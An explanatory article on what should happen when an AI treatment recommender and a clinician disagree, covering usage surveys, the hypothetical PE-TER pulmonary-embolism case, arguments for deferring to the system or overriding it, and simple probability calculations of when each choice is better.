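# When an AI treatment recommendation conflicts with a clinician's judgement

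## How a clinician and a treatment system come to disagree

A treatment recommender is software that proposes a treatment, a dose or a management plan for a particular patient. Hospitals have used simple versions for decades. Since 2024, hundreds of thousands of American clinicians have also begun asking language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, about treatment. The clinician responsible for the patient normally makes the final decision, and sooner or later will prefer a different course from the one the software recommends.

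Writers on medical ethics and law have proposed four main responses. The clinician might defer, adopting the recommendation in place of their own judgement, or override the recommendation. They might seek another opinion or more evidence before doing either. Or they might treat the choice as one that depends on the patient's values. The best response depends partly on facts such as how much a clinician can find out about the system and what happens to patients afterwards.

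Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, use "disagreement" for any situation in which the system's output diverges from the clinician's preferred course of action. This definition doesn't require the software to believe anything, so even a pop-up warning can count as disagreement.

### What the software shows the clinician

Pop-up warnings are the oldest kind of treatment recommender, and they run on fixed rules. When a doctor orders a drug in the electronic record, the software checks the order against the patient's allergies, other medicines and kidney function. If a rule matches, a warning appears, usually with a reason, such as that two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding or that the dose is too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can change the order or dismiss the warning, and doctors dismiss a great many.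 When the warning gives a reason, the doctor can at least see where the disagreement comes from. For example, the doctor can see that a rule about two drugs doesn't account for a specialist having deliberately chosen the pair last week.

Other models are trained on patient outcomes. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) describes one called the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London built for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Severe sepsis lowers blood pressure, and doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Traditionally they set a target pressure, gave fluids until the patient stopped improving, and then started vasopressors. The AI Clinician has no target pressure. Its developers trained it on the records of thousands of past patients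 using reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from rewards which actions tend to end well, and they rewarded survival. The system uses 48 items from a patient's record to recommend broad dose ranges for fluids and vasopressors over the next four hours. In 2020 it was still a proof of concept, and its developers were testing it on old records without anyone acting on its advice.

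A clinician using such a system gets a dose band and very little explanation for it. The system is opaque, meaning that users cannot see how it got from its inputs to its output, and Habli and colleagues add that often the designers cannot either. Some disagreements can still be traced to the design. The AI Clinician treats each decision as depending only on the patient's present state, so it can recommend a sudden jump in vasopressor dose that clinicians would ordinarily avoid. It also has only the data in the patient's record, so it may accept a bizarre blood result that a clinician might discount as a laboratory error.

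Language-model assistants give the clinician far more to read. The best documented is OpenEvidence, an American platform for health professionals. The clinician types a question in ordinary words, and the software writes an answer with direct links to its sources (Gesund.at, *KI im Praxisalltag*, 2026). In July 2026 the company added a display that rates the quality of the cited literature using GRADE, a standard scheme for grading medical evidence (Pennic, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*, 2026). This is useful, but JAMA's editors warned, alongside a large study of the platform, that a link to a source doesn't show that the model read it correctly or that the finding applies to this patient.

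Some assistants are built into the electronic record and can draw on the patient's chart. With others, the clinician has to describe the patient, and anything missing from the description cannot affect the answer. Privacy rules can limit the description further. MaineHealth, for instance, tells its doctors not to enter protected health information into OpenEvidence, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). A doctor and an assistant may therefore disagree simply because the doctor knows things about the patient that the description left out.

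### How many clinicians use AI for treatment

More than half of American physicians in a November survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, said they use AI daily, and Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reports that their use is spreading from paperwork to clinical decisions. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 72% of responding physicians had at least one use of AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The association's headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who were merely aware of AI in their practice.) Some 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 17% used it to assist diagnosis, and 30% used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. This last use is the closest to treatment planning,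 but the survey doesn't separate the three kinds of document, and a progress note may not propose any treatment.

In October 2026 Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published in JAMA an analysis of 952,008 American clinicians who had sent OpenEvidence about 271 million questions since January 2024. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that time, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Gesund.at reports that 33.1% of physicians' questions concerned treatment and management, more than twice the 13.9% that concerned diagnosis, and that 14.1% asked for information about drugs.

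Clinicians also often asked about fields other than their own. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) notes that the share of such questions ranged from 35% to 88% across specialties and was highest in emergency medicine. A clinician asking about another field has less knowledge to check an answer against, and may have no firm view for the answer to contradict.

These numbers warrant caution because three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and JAMA's publisher licenses content to the platform. The balance between treatment and diagnosis may also be specific to OpenEvidence, since roughly 40% of AI searches on another medical reference tool were about diagnoses, according to KevinMD's *Doctors using AI are not being replaced by it* (2026). The researchers counted questions but did not measure whether the answers were right or how often a clinician had already settled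 on a different plan.

Not every treatment question produces a recommendation. A doctor who looks up a drug's side effects is using the system as a reference book. But Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, has described a common kind of query in which the physician gives a patient's profile and other conditions and asks what to do. When the system answers that question, it is recommending a treatment. Utah has gone further. By January 2026 the state had begun a pilot of AI-supported prescribing, according to Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026).

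### Why treatment differs from diagnosis

Much of the research on medical AI concerns diagnosis, where a later test can often show whether the doctor or the program was right. A biopsy, for example, will usually settle whether a mole is cancerous. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the term "accuracy" fits treatment recommendations less well, and they use "performance" instead.

A clinician and a treatment system can disagree when more than one treatment is acceptable. Clinicians treat sepsis in different ways, for example, and specialists still debate the balance between fluids and vasopressors. Over time, the favoured balance has shifted towards vasopressors. A recommendation that looks wrong to one intensive care doctor may be what a colleague would have ordered.

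Outcomes are also uncertain, and the clinician sees only the outcome of the option chosen. A patient who bleeds on a blood thinner might have died of a clot without it, and one who recovers without the drug might have recovered either way. Trials can show which treatment does better on average, but no test can show what the other choice would have done for a particular patient.

Patients' preferences can also lead to disagreement. Two people with the same clot and the same risks may reasonably choose different treatments if one dreads another bleed and the other dreads sudden death. Training data cannot settle how much each outcome should matter to them. A system's developers have to choose its goal, and for the AI Clinician they chose avoiding death. That is sensible when about a fifth of the patients die within 90 days, but it would be a poor guide for someone who cares more about going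 home able to live independently.

Most published evaluations of tools like OpenEvidence test diagnosis or questions in the style of medical licensing exams, according to a Swiss commentary on the JAMA study titled *OpenEvidence* (2026). Little is known about how reliably these tools choose a treatment or a dose, which is much of what clinicians use them for.

### The four possible results

Suppose for the moment that a recommendation is either right or wrong, where "right" means the best course for this patient, given what the patient wants and the evidence available at the time. A recommendation can be right and still turn out badly, as when a patient bleeds after a sound decision. When the clinician and the system disagree, there are four possible results.

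| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | The patient gets the better treatment, which the clinician alone would not have chosen | The patient misses the better treatment (the error typical of algorithm aversion) |
| **Advice is wrong** | The patient gets the worse treatment (the error typical of automation bias) | The patient gets the better treatment, because the clinician caught the system's error |

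Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. Habli and colleagues describe a situation where this could happen. Electronic records do not capture everything about a patient's fluid balance, so the AI Clinician might recommend more fluid for a patient who any clinician at the bedside can see already has too much. A doctor who gives the fluid anyway makes the error in the lower left of the table. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when its record is better than one's own, and it produces the error in the upper right. For example, a doctor who sees a system make one bad recommendation might ignore the next fifty good ones.

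Both terms describe tendencies, so a single bad result is not proof of either. A doctor who follows wrong advice has been unlucky if nothing at the bedside contradicted it.

The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is good and rejecting it when it is bad. How often a clinician follows advice is a poor measure of this. In a hypothetical set of 100 disagreements, exactly one side is right each time, and the system is right in 70. A clinician who always follows the system chooses the right treatment 70 times, and one who always overrides it does so 30 times. Two other clinicians each follow the advice 70 times. One follows exactly the 70 good recommendations and is right every time. The other picks at random which recommendations to follow, and on average follows 49 good ones and rejects 9 bad ones, for a total of 58 correct treatments, which is fewer than the 70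 from always following the system.

The table doesn't cover false confirmation, where the clinician and the system agree but are both wrong. Because they don't disagree, nothing prompts anyone to look again. The table also leaves out disagreements in which both sides are wrong or each is partly right, possibilities that Pozzi and colleagues stress.

### PE-TER and Dr Parker

Pozzi and colleagues built their paper around a hypothetical case, which they drafted with help from clinical experts. A 75-year-old comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut in the past. A CT scan shows a small subsegmental pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in one of the lung's smaller arteries.

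The death rate of untreated pulmonary embolism may be as high as 30%, though that figure covers all acute cases, not only small clots like this one. The standard treatment is anticoagulation, with drugs such as heparin that stop the clot growing and new ones forming. These drugs can also cause serious bleeding, and this patient has bled before. Some studies suggest that clots this small do not always need treatment, especially in patients at high risk of bleeding, but the evidence is mixed. Clinical guidelines leave room for the physician's discretion.

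The hospital uses PE-TER, an imaginary system. The paper that describes it reports no known real system that recommends treatment for pulmonary embolism, though several help to diagnose it. PE-TER can recommend close monitoring without drugs, a short course of anticoagulation, full-dose anticoagulation, or thrombolysis, which dissolves clots and is reserved for exceptional cases. Its developers have validated it. It performs about as well as human clinicians and has been in routine use for more than five years. For this patient, it recommends full-dose anticoagulation. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, favours close monitoring without drugs.

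PE-TER and Dr Parker reach these positions from different information. PE-TER compares the patient's data with similar patients' data and outcomes, and among comparable stable patients the full dose worked best. The paper calls these comparison patients "overall healthy", which seems inconsistent with kidney disease and a past bleed, and a real clinician might well ask about that first. Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable and responsive. She has also heard the patient's worries about anticoagulants, which come from past bad experiences with them.

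How much weight she should give PE-TER's output depends on what kind of source it is. An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed and reliable on a question as oneself. A doctor who learns that a peer disagrees has some reason to be less sure. PE-TER's record makes it look like a peer, but Pozzi and colleagues doubt that the concept extends to software, because the usual criteria, such as intelligence and freedom from bias, hardly apply to it.

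An epistemic authority has a stronger claim. The paper adopts the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition, on which an authority's word gives us a reason to disregard our other evidence on the matter. If PE-TER were an authority on this decision, Dr Parker should set aside her own reading of the case, including what she makes of the patient's worries. If its output is only one more piece of evidence, she has to weigh it against everything else she knows. PE-TER's opacity makes that hard, because she may be unable to tell whether it has already given the earlier bleed due weight.

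### Supporting a decision either way

The problem predates today's language models. *Should Watson Be Consulted for a Second Opinion?* (Luxton, 2019) discusses a fictional patient, Ms L, aged 63, whose leukaemia is not responding to chemotherapy. Her specialist wonders whether to consult Watson, a question-answering system that IBM marketed for cancer care. Watson took in a description of the patient, searched the patient's data and the medical literature, and returned a ranked list of options, each with a confidence score and written supporting evidence.

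Luxton considered what should happen if Watson contradicted the physician's view or the usual clinical standard, for example by recommending an unusual drug or no drug at all. Physicians, he wrote, "must be able to support their decision to follow or not to follow" such advice. They must also understand the possible clinical and legal consequences. Neither the system's recommendation nor the physician's authority is enough to justify the decision.

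He also suggested reducing such conflicts by building in rules that limit recommendations to current clinical standards. These rules would block some dangerous advice, but also any unconventional advice that happened to be better. They would not help Dr Parker, because the guidelines on small clots allow both her plan and PE-TER's. She still needs defensible reasons either to give a full dose of blood thinner to a patient who has bled before, or to leave a clot untreated against the recommendation of a system whose record is about as good as her colleagues'.

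## The case for deferring to the system

The argument for deferring is that clinicians owe their patients the judgement most likely to be right, and the system is right more often than they are. On this view, a clinician who disagrees with the system should adopt its recommendation.

Doctors already defer to colleagues who know more. Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, describe a general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan. The GP should adopt the opinion of an MRI expert, because the expert knows more, makes fewer mistakes and predicts better. If an AI system outdoes the expert in these respects, the expert has the same reason to defer to it. Bjerring and Busch call this an epistemic obligation, meaning a duty about what to believe given the sources available.

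Bjerring and Busch argue that clinicians are obliged to defer only to systems that outperform them, but they assume such systems rather than showing that any exist. They acknowledge that researchers struggled to reproduce published results and that developers were not required to report where their systems failed, but they call these problems "childhood diseases" and set them aside. The obligation also holds only when other things are equal, which they might not be if medical judgement includes practical know-how that nobody can put into software, or if the patient has a right to refuse AI-assisted treatment.

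Most of Bjerring and Busch's paper is about a drawback of deferring. A clinician who follows an opaque system cannot explain to the patient why it recommends a particular treatment. Bjerring and Busch think this conflicts with the ideal of doctor and patient deciding together, and they do not resolve the conflict.

Grote and Berens (2020) are more guarded. In their example, which Pozzi and colleagues recount, a dermatologist and a software program classify a skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. Their confidence levels are hard to compare, since neural networks are often overconfident and a doctor's 80% certainty may not match a program's score of 0.8. The dermatologist also can't ask the software for its reasons. Even so, Grote and Berens write that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice", because the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts.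 In a closing passage that the blog Econsalut (2020) reproduces, they add that the problems they raise don't amount to a "knockout argument" against using such software.

A clinician's reason for deferring depends on how the developers trained the system. If several dermatologists labelled the training images, a junior doctor who follows the software is in effect following a panel of seniors. The AI Clinician learned which doses to recommend from past patients' outcomes, so its advice may not match what any panel would say. To justify deferring to it, a clinician needs evidence of how well its advice works.

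Pozzi and colleagues object that clinicians must answer to their patients for a treatment, so they must be able to reconstruct the reasons for it. But a system's good track record is a reason to follow its recommendation, and patients routinely accept specialists' advice on the same basis. It is a weak reason to give a patient who asks why this drug was chosen over another.

### Statistical rules against clinical judgement

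Evidence that formulas can beat experts predates computers in hospitals. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared specialists' informal judgement with rules based on the rates of past outcomes. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) retells Meehl's argument and explains why it works.

The earliest study Meehl found concerned parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners in Illinois on 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether they had held a job, with one point for each favourable factor. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

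Burgess then compared a version of this rule with two prison psychiatrists. When the rule predicted that a man would comply with his parole, it was right 86% of the time, while the psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time. When it predicted a violation, it was right 51% of the time, and the psychiatrists 30% and 51%. The rule was at most one point more accurate than the better psychiatrist on each type of prediction, but it had to classify everyone, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

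Later reviews found the same pattern. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that formal rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Recht's breakdown of its 136 comparisons shows that the rules were more accurate by at least five percentage points in 46%, the two methods were within about five points of each other in 48%, and clinicians were clearly more accurate in fewer than 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 predictions by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 52% favoured statistics and 10% favoured clinicians. These results strongly support the view that a good rule seldom does worse than a clinician. But a large share of the comparisons were near ties, and in those cases deferring would gain the patient little.

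Recht argues that statistical prediction beats clinical judgement almost by definition when researchers give both the same data and score them on averages. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and a drug helps 70 of them. The best yes-or-no forecast for each patient is that the drug will help, which is right 70 times. A clinician who picks 20 patients at random as exceptions will be right only 62 times on average. To beat 70, the clinician has to know something that isn't in the records.

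The same holds for forecasts in the form of probabilities. Let *q* be the share of patients with identical records who do well, and let *p* be the forecast for each of them. A common scoring method, the Brier score, charges a penalty of (*p* − 1)² for a patient who does well and *p*² for one who doesn't. The average penalty is

*q*(*p* − 1)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

and it is smallest when *p* = *q*. The best forecast is therefore the group's own success rate, which a table of past cases estimates directly.

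Meehl accepted that a clinician may notice something the table leaves out, such as a broken leg in someone predicted to go to the cinema. But he pointed out that researchers can count how often clinicians are right when they declare a case to be different. If they do worse than the table on those occasions too, he thought, we should ignore them, and "always the actuary will have the final word". A clinician who overrides a recommendation because "this patient is an exception" is also making a kind of prediction, and a hospital could record how often such predictions are right.

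Meehl limited the claim to questions with a short list of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and he thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended problems. The claim also depends on the future resembling the past. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades even though they lose their accuracy within years.

Choosing a treatment is also harder than predicting an outcome. A rule might correctly predict that sepsis patients on high doses of vasopressors often die, because doctors give high doses to the sickest patients. That wouldn't show that a lower dose would save anyone. A system that learns from hospital records has to separate a treatment's effect from doctors' reasons for giving it, and success at forecasting parole violations is no evidence that software can do this.

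Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that doctors should treat AI as a useful tool and not defer to it as an authority, because machine learning finds correlations while medicine tries to learn why a treatment works. They report a reply by the philosopher Alex London, who points out that doctors prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without knowing why it works. Kerasidou and Kerasidou answer that medicine at least tries to fill such gaps, for example with randomised trials.

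A trial can show that lithium works without explaining how, and a trial could do the same for a treatment recommender by comparing patients whose doctors follow it with those whose doctors don't. The lack of an explanation is strongest as an objection to systems supported only by old records.

### The argument for AI alone

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) go further than asking clinicians to defer. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion essay published in JAMA that August, they argue that on medicine's cognitive tasks, AI working alone is likely to give better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. Two of the five tasks they list concern treatment: prescribing in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

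Some of the evidence for deferring to the system concerns treatment directly. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that in 159 simulated consultations, a Google system called AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, against 37% for licensed primary care physicians. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The difference is impressive, but part of it may come from how often software can check in with a patient rather than from better judgement about the dose.

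The essay's most controversial claim is that a supervising physician worsens the results of an AI system that outperforms physicians. The essay cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Combining humans with AI improved results where humans alone had done better than the AI, but lowered performance where the AI alone had done better. In one study of diagnosis, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while physicians using it scored 76%. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies is weaker support because it found that human-AI teams did no better than AI alone, not that they did worse.

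Emanuel and colleagues blame algorithm aversion, which they say is strongest among highly trained experts, and the loss of skill that may come with relying on AI. In an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel argued that if the AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrides it is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one.

Some of the authors stand to gain if regulators and hospitals accept this argument. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary care company. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Emanuel, a bioethicist and health policy expert, is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. The fourth author, Abe Baker-Butler, is Emanuel's research assistant. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but the essay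 is an opinion piece, so its authors chose which studies to emphasise. They set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is fair, since the field moves so fast. Newer models have also replaced the ones the authors rely on, as epocrates notes, so the published scores may well understate what current systems can do.

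The American Medical Association rejects the essay's conclusion. John Whyte, its chief executive, said that physicians "have to be in the loop", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). On LinkedIn, Whyte conceded that Emanuel may be right about the individual tasks, but said that "medicine is not a collection of tasks".

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* (2026), the physician Sumant Ranji draws on decades of efforts to improve hospital care. Hospitals have often improved a process, such as ordering the right test or following a guideline, and found that patients did no better. Ranji thinks AI research also risks assuming that better processes will lead to better outcomes. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where an AI tool improved written treatment plans but did not reduce the rate of treatment failure.

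The AMIE result fits this description, since it shows only that the system's prescriptions looked more appropriate in simulated cases. The insulin trial comes closer to measuring patient outcomes, but reaching the right dose sooner is not the same as avoiding the complications of diabetes. The authors accept that few of their studies took place in real clinics. But the gap Ranji points to affects both sides of a disagreement, because a doctor's credentials don't prove that the doctor's plan will help the patient any more than good scores prove that the system's will.

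### How often the system is right when the two disagree

If a system is right more often than a clinician on yes-or-no choices with one right answer, it must also be right more often when the two disagree. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so the system's better record can only come from the cases where they disagree.

Let the system be right with probability *a* and the clinician with probability *c*. Each of these figures includes the cases where both are right:

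*a* = (both right) + (only the system right)

*c* = (both right) + (only the clinician right)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the cases where both are right:

*a* − *c* = (only the system right) − (only the clinician right)

If the system is right in 90 of every 100 cases and the clinician in 80, the cases where only the system is right outnumber those where only the clinician is right by 10, no matter how their errors are correlated.

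The correlation between the clinician's errors and the system's affects how often the two disagree. If *D* is the share of all cases in which they disagree, *a* is the system's accuracy and *c* is the clinician's, the system is right in a fraction ½ + (*a* − *c*)/(2*D*) of the disagreements. The table shows three possibilities for *a* = 0.90 and *c* = 0.80. Errors are independent when the system is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the clinician is wrong.

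| Per 100 patients | Both right | Only system right | Only clinician right | Both wrong | Disagreements in which the system is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 | 69% |
| Errors never coincide | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 67% |
| Clinician shares every system error | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The system is right in two thirds of the disagreements even in the least favourable row. In every row, a clinician who always defers is right for 90 patients instead of 80. If the system were right 99.9% of the time, which is Emanuel's figure, and its errors were independent of the same clinician's, it would be right in more than 99% of disagreements.

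In the last row, the clinician also makes every error the system makes, so disagreements never reveal the system's errors. The ten patients affected by these shared errors are cases of false confirmation, and no policy for handling disagreements would help them.

The case for deferring depends heavily on the size of *a* − *c*. PE-TER performs about as well as human clinicians, so *a* and *c* are roughly equal and the formula gives one half. If Dr Parker is a typical clinician, the argument gives her no more reason to adopt PE-TER's full dose of anticoagulant than to keep her own plan. To have more reason to defer, she would need evidence that the system does better than she does.

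### What the calculation assumes

A system's accuracy has to be measured on patients like the one being treated, because a system that does well on average can still do badly for some groups. Suppose that in some hard subgroup the system is right 60% of the time and the clinician 70%. If their errors are independent, only the system is right for 18 of every 100 patients, and only the clinician is right for 28. The system is right in 39% of these 46 disagreements, so the clinician should usually override it.

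The overall record might not show this. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are in the hard subgroup, and the system is still right for 90% of all patients and the clinician for 80%. If errors are independent within each group, the hard cases make up 10% of the patients but about 18% of the disagreements. A clinician who disagrees with the system therefore has some reason to suspect a hard case.

A clinician who always deferred to the system would be right for 900 patients. One who could recognise the hard subgroup and overrode the system only for those patients would be right for 910, but this small gain disappears if the clinician often mistakes ordinary patients for hard ones.

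Physicians probably do at least as well as AI in some groups of cases. Medical Economics reports that Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, including in cases with atypical features. One sepsis model also performed worse in complex cases.

The calculation also assumes two options, and treatment often involves more. PE-TER can choose among four. When there are more than two, the system and the clinician can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose the system picks the best option 50% of the time and the clinician 40%, that their errors are independent, and that they never choose the same wrong option. In 100 patients they disagree 80 times. The system is right in 30 of those cases, the clinician in 20 and neither in the other 30. Deferring to the system still gets the best option for 10 more patients than relying on the clinician, as before.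 But the system is wrong in 50 of the 80 disagreements, so it may be worth looking for a third option. The system and the clinician can also disagree and both be right, if two treatments are equally good, as they may be for some patients with sepsis. In that case it doesn't matter whose choice is followed.

Counting right and wrong answers gives every error the same weight, so a system that makes fewer errors could still do more harm if those errors are more dangerous.

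The last assumption is that the clinician knows nothing relevant that the system lacks. Researchers often compare the two on identical data, which makes the comparison fair but unlike hospital practice. Bjerring and Busch cite a study in which a system used retinal scans to recommend referrals for eye disease. The system's error rate was 5.5%, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. The differences shrank considerably when the clinicians also had the patient histories and notes they would normally use.

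Bjerring and Busch respond by assuming that future systems will have more information than even expert clinicians. Systems that read the whole electronic record are a step in that direction, but they can use only what someone has recorded. Dr Parker has talked to the patient about what happened with anticoagulants in the past, and nothing in the case suggests that PE-TER has data from that conversation. She can't tell from a success rate measured on scans or records alone how reliable her own judgement is when she also considers what the patient told her.

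## The case for letting the clinician's judgement prevail

Dr Parker has information about her patient that PE-TER probably lacks, which is the most familiar reason for letting a clinician's judgement prevail. Two other arguments don't depend on the clinician having more information. One is that the clinician is responsible for the decision and must be able to give reasons for it. The other is that a human who can reject a recommendation protects patients when the system fails.

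### Facts the system doesn't have

The standard example comes from Paul Meehl. A formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema tonight, but the person has just broken a leg. Nobody sensible who knew about the leg would trust the forecast. Broken legs are too rare for the formula's author to have included them, but in this case the injury is certain and its effect is obvious. Writers on prediction now call such exceptions broken-leg cases.

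Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case from an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada, that seems to support letting the clinician's judgement prevail. An elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged sepsis. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, the nurse who examined her, to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. He warned that her kidneys were failing and that the extra fluid might flood her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the order, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

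The catheter resembles Meehl's broken leg, because Hart could see it and explain why it mattered. But the article doesn't say whether the woman had sepsis or how she fared, and the hospital said it could not comment on a specific case, so the article can't show that the fluids would have harmed her. Hart objected to the treatment, not the diagnosis, so the alert may have been right about sepsis. A hospital could also fix this particular problem by having the software check for dialysis, much as drug warnings already check kidney function.

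Most facts are less decisive than a broken leg, and probability theory gives a rough test for them. Let *s* be the chance that the recommendation is right before the clinician notices the new fact. If there are two options and exactly one is right, the clinician should override when

P(fact | recommendation wrong) / P(fact | recommendation right) > *s* / (1 − *s*)

The left side compares how common the fact is among patients for whom the recommendation is wrong with how common it is among those for whom the recommendation is right. If *s* is 70%, the fact has to be more than 2.3 times as common in the first group, and if *s* is 95%, more than 19 times. A broken leg easily passes this test, but a vague sense of unease might not.

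The test also works only if the system hasn't already used the fact, because otherwise the clinician would be counting it twice. Dr Parker can't rule out that the system used the earlier bleed, but it probably hasn't used what the patient told her about anticoagulants.

### What clinicians notice but can't easily explain

Clinicians also rely on tacit knowledge, meaning things they can recognise but struggle to put into words. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Health, told Scientific American that she sometimes doesn't "feel right" about a patient because of how their skin looks or feels. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, said in the same article that models will never have all the data a clinician has. The models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out how a patient walks or answers questions.

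Some evidence suggests that this kind of knowledge is real. In 2023, Beebe's hospital introduced the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, in its bone marrow transplant unit. It dropped the device after about a year. Beebe said nurses had noticed the sickest patients' problems much faster than the sensor did. The hospital said only that the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Beebe, a union representative, had questioned the device before it arrived.

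Better evidence comes from Concern, a system that researchers at Columbia University built to measure nurses' intuition. It tracks how often nurses check on a patient and what kind of checks they make. The researchers found that patients often deteriorated after nurses had stepped up their checks and written notes such as "seems off". *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that in initial results the model warned of trouble five to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods. Nurses evidently pick up real signs of decline. But Concern also shows that once the record reflects their unease, software can use it too, which reduces the clinician's advantage.

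Clinicians' confidence in their own instincts is weaker evidence. For *Nothing works without the doctor* (2022), Samhammer, Roller and colleagues interviewed 14 physicians who care for kidney transplant patients. One said that very experienced clinicians sometimes decide on gut instinct, and that many times those decisions "were not wrong".

Before the interviews, the same 14 physicians had predicted which patients would reject or lose their transplanted kidney within 90 days, first alone and then with an AI system's help. The researchers scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a forecaster rates a patient who later has the problem as riskier than one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The physicians scored about 0.64 for rejection and 0.8 for loss of the kidney, with or without the system's help. The system had scored 0.83 and 0.95 in its developers' validation.

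These forecasts show why a clinician's memory of successful hunches isn't enough, though they don't show that the physicians would have treated anyone badly, because the physicians weren't choosing treatments. Meehl's count of successful and failed exceptions would be a better guide, and researchers have tried something similar in experiments on whether clinicians choose their overrides well.

### Answering for the decision

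The second argument is that the clinician should choose the treatment because the clinician is responsible to the patient for it. The World Medical Association's International Code of Medical Ethics says that physicians "must take responsibility for their individual medical decisions" and must not change sound professional judgements because of instructions that conflict with medical considerations.

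Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, explain why physicians' discretion has limits. Patients may refuse treatment for bad reasons or none because it is their own life, whereas physicians have discretion only because it helps patients, since no general guideline can cover every individual's circumstances. Limiting that discretion would be legitimate if something else served patients better. They conclude that a physician has no right to ignore AI support that demonstrably leads to better decisions for patients. But the physician may reject a particular recommendation, and is sometimes obliged to, if there are arguments that it isn't best for this patient.

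This seems right, and it means that responsibility alone can't settle a disagreement. A GP who follows a specialist's advice is still responsible for the treatment, and a clinician who follows a well-tested system could be too. The World Medical Association's rule is aimed at instructions that have no medical basis, such as an order to save money, whereas a recommendation from a validated system has one. Being responsible also doesn't make an override easier to defend, because the clinician needs reasons for that choice as well.

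The demand for reasons also conflicts with the appeal to tacit knowledge. Hart could point to a catheter, but a clinician who only feels that something is wrong has much less to tell the patient, or a colleague who asks why the recommended treatment was withheld. Such a feeling is a good reason to examine the patient again, which may reveal a fact the clinician can state.

Many future doctors think the physician should have the last word. McLennan, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, surveyed new medical students at Munich's two universities in October 2019. The students considered a treatment decision on which a physician disagreed with a "well-tested and accurate" algorithm. Of the 833 who answered, 687 (82.5%) agreed that the physician's judgement should be followed, and 70 (8.4%) agreed that the algorithm's should.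 Students rated each statement separately, and 30.5% agreed that the patient should choose which to follow.

Doubts about the software's accuracy don't fully explain this. In the same survey, 528 of the 844 students agreed that more accurate treatment decisions were an important possible advantage of AI, so at least 371 students (44% of the total) must have agreed with that and also sided with the physician. About 80% were concerned that AI could undermine physicians' autonomy, and 82% that it could make it unclear who is liable for an error.

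The survey measures a widely shared intuition, but it can't show that the intuition is correct. The students were in the first days of their course and had a median age of 19, and nearly two thirds did not feel well informed about AI in medicine. They answered three years before ChatGPT appeared, so students today might respond differently.

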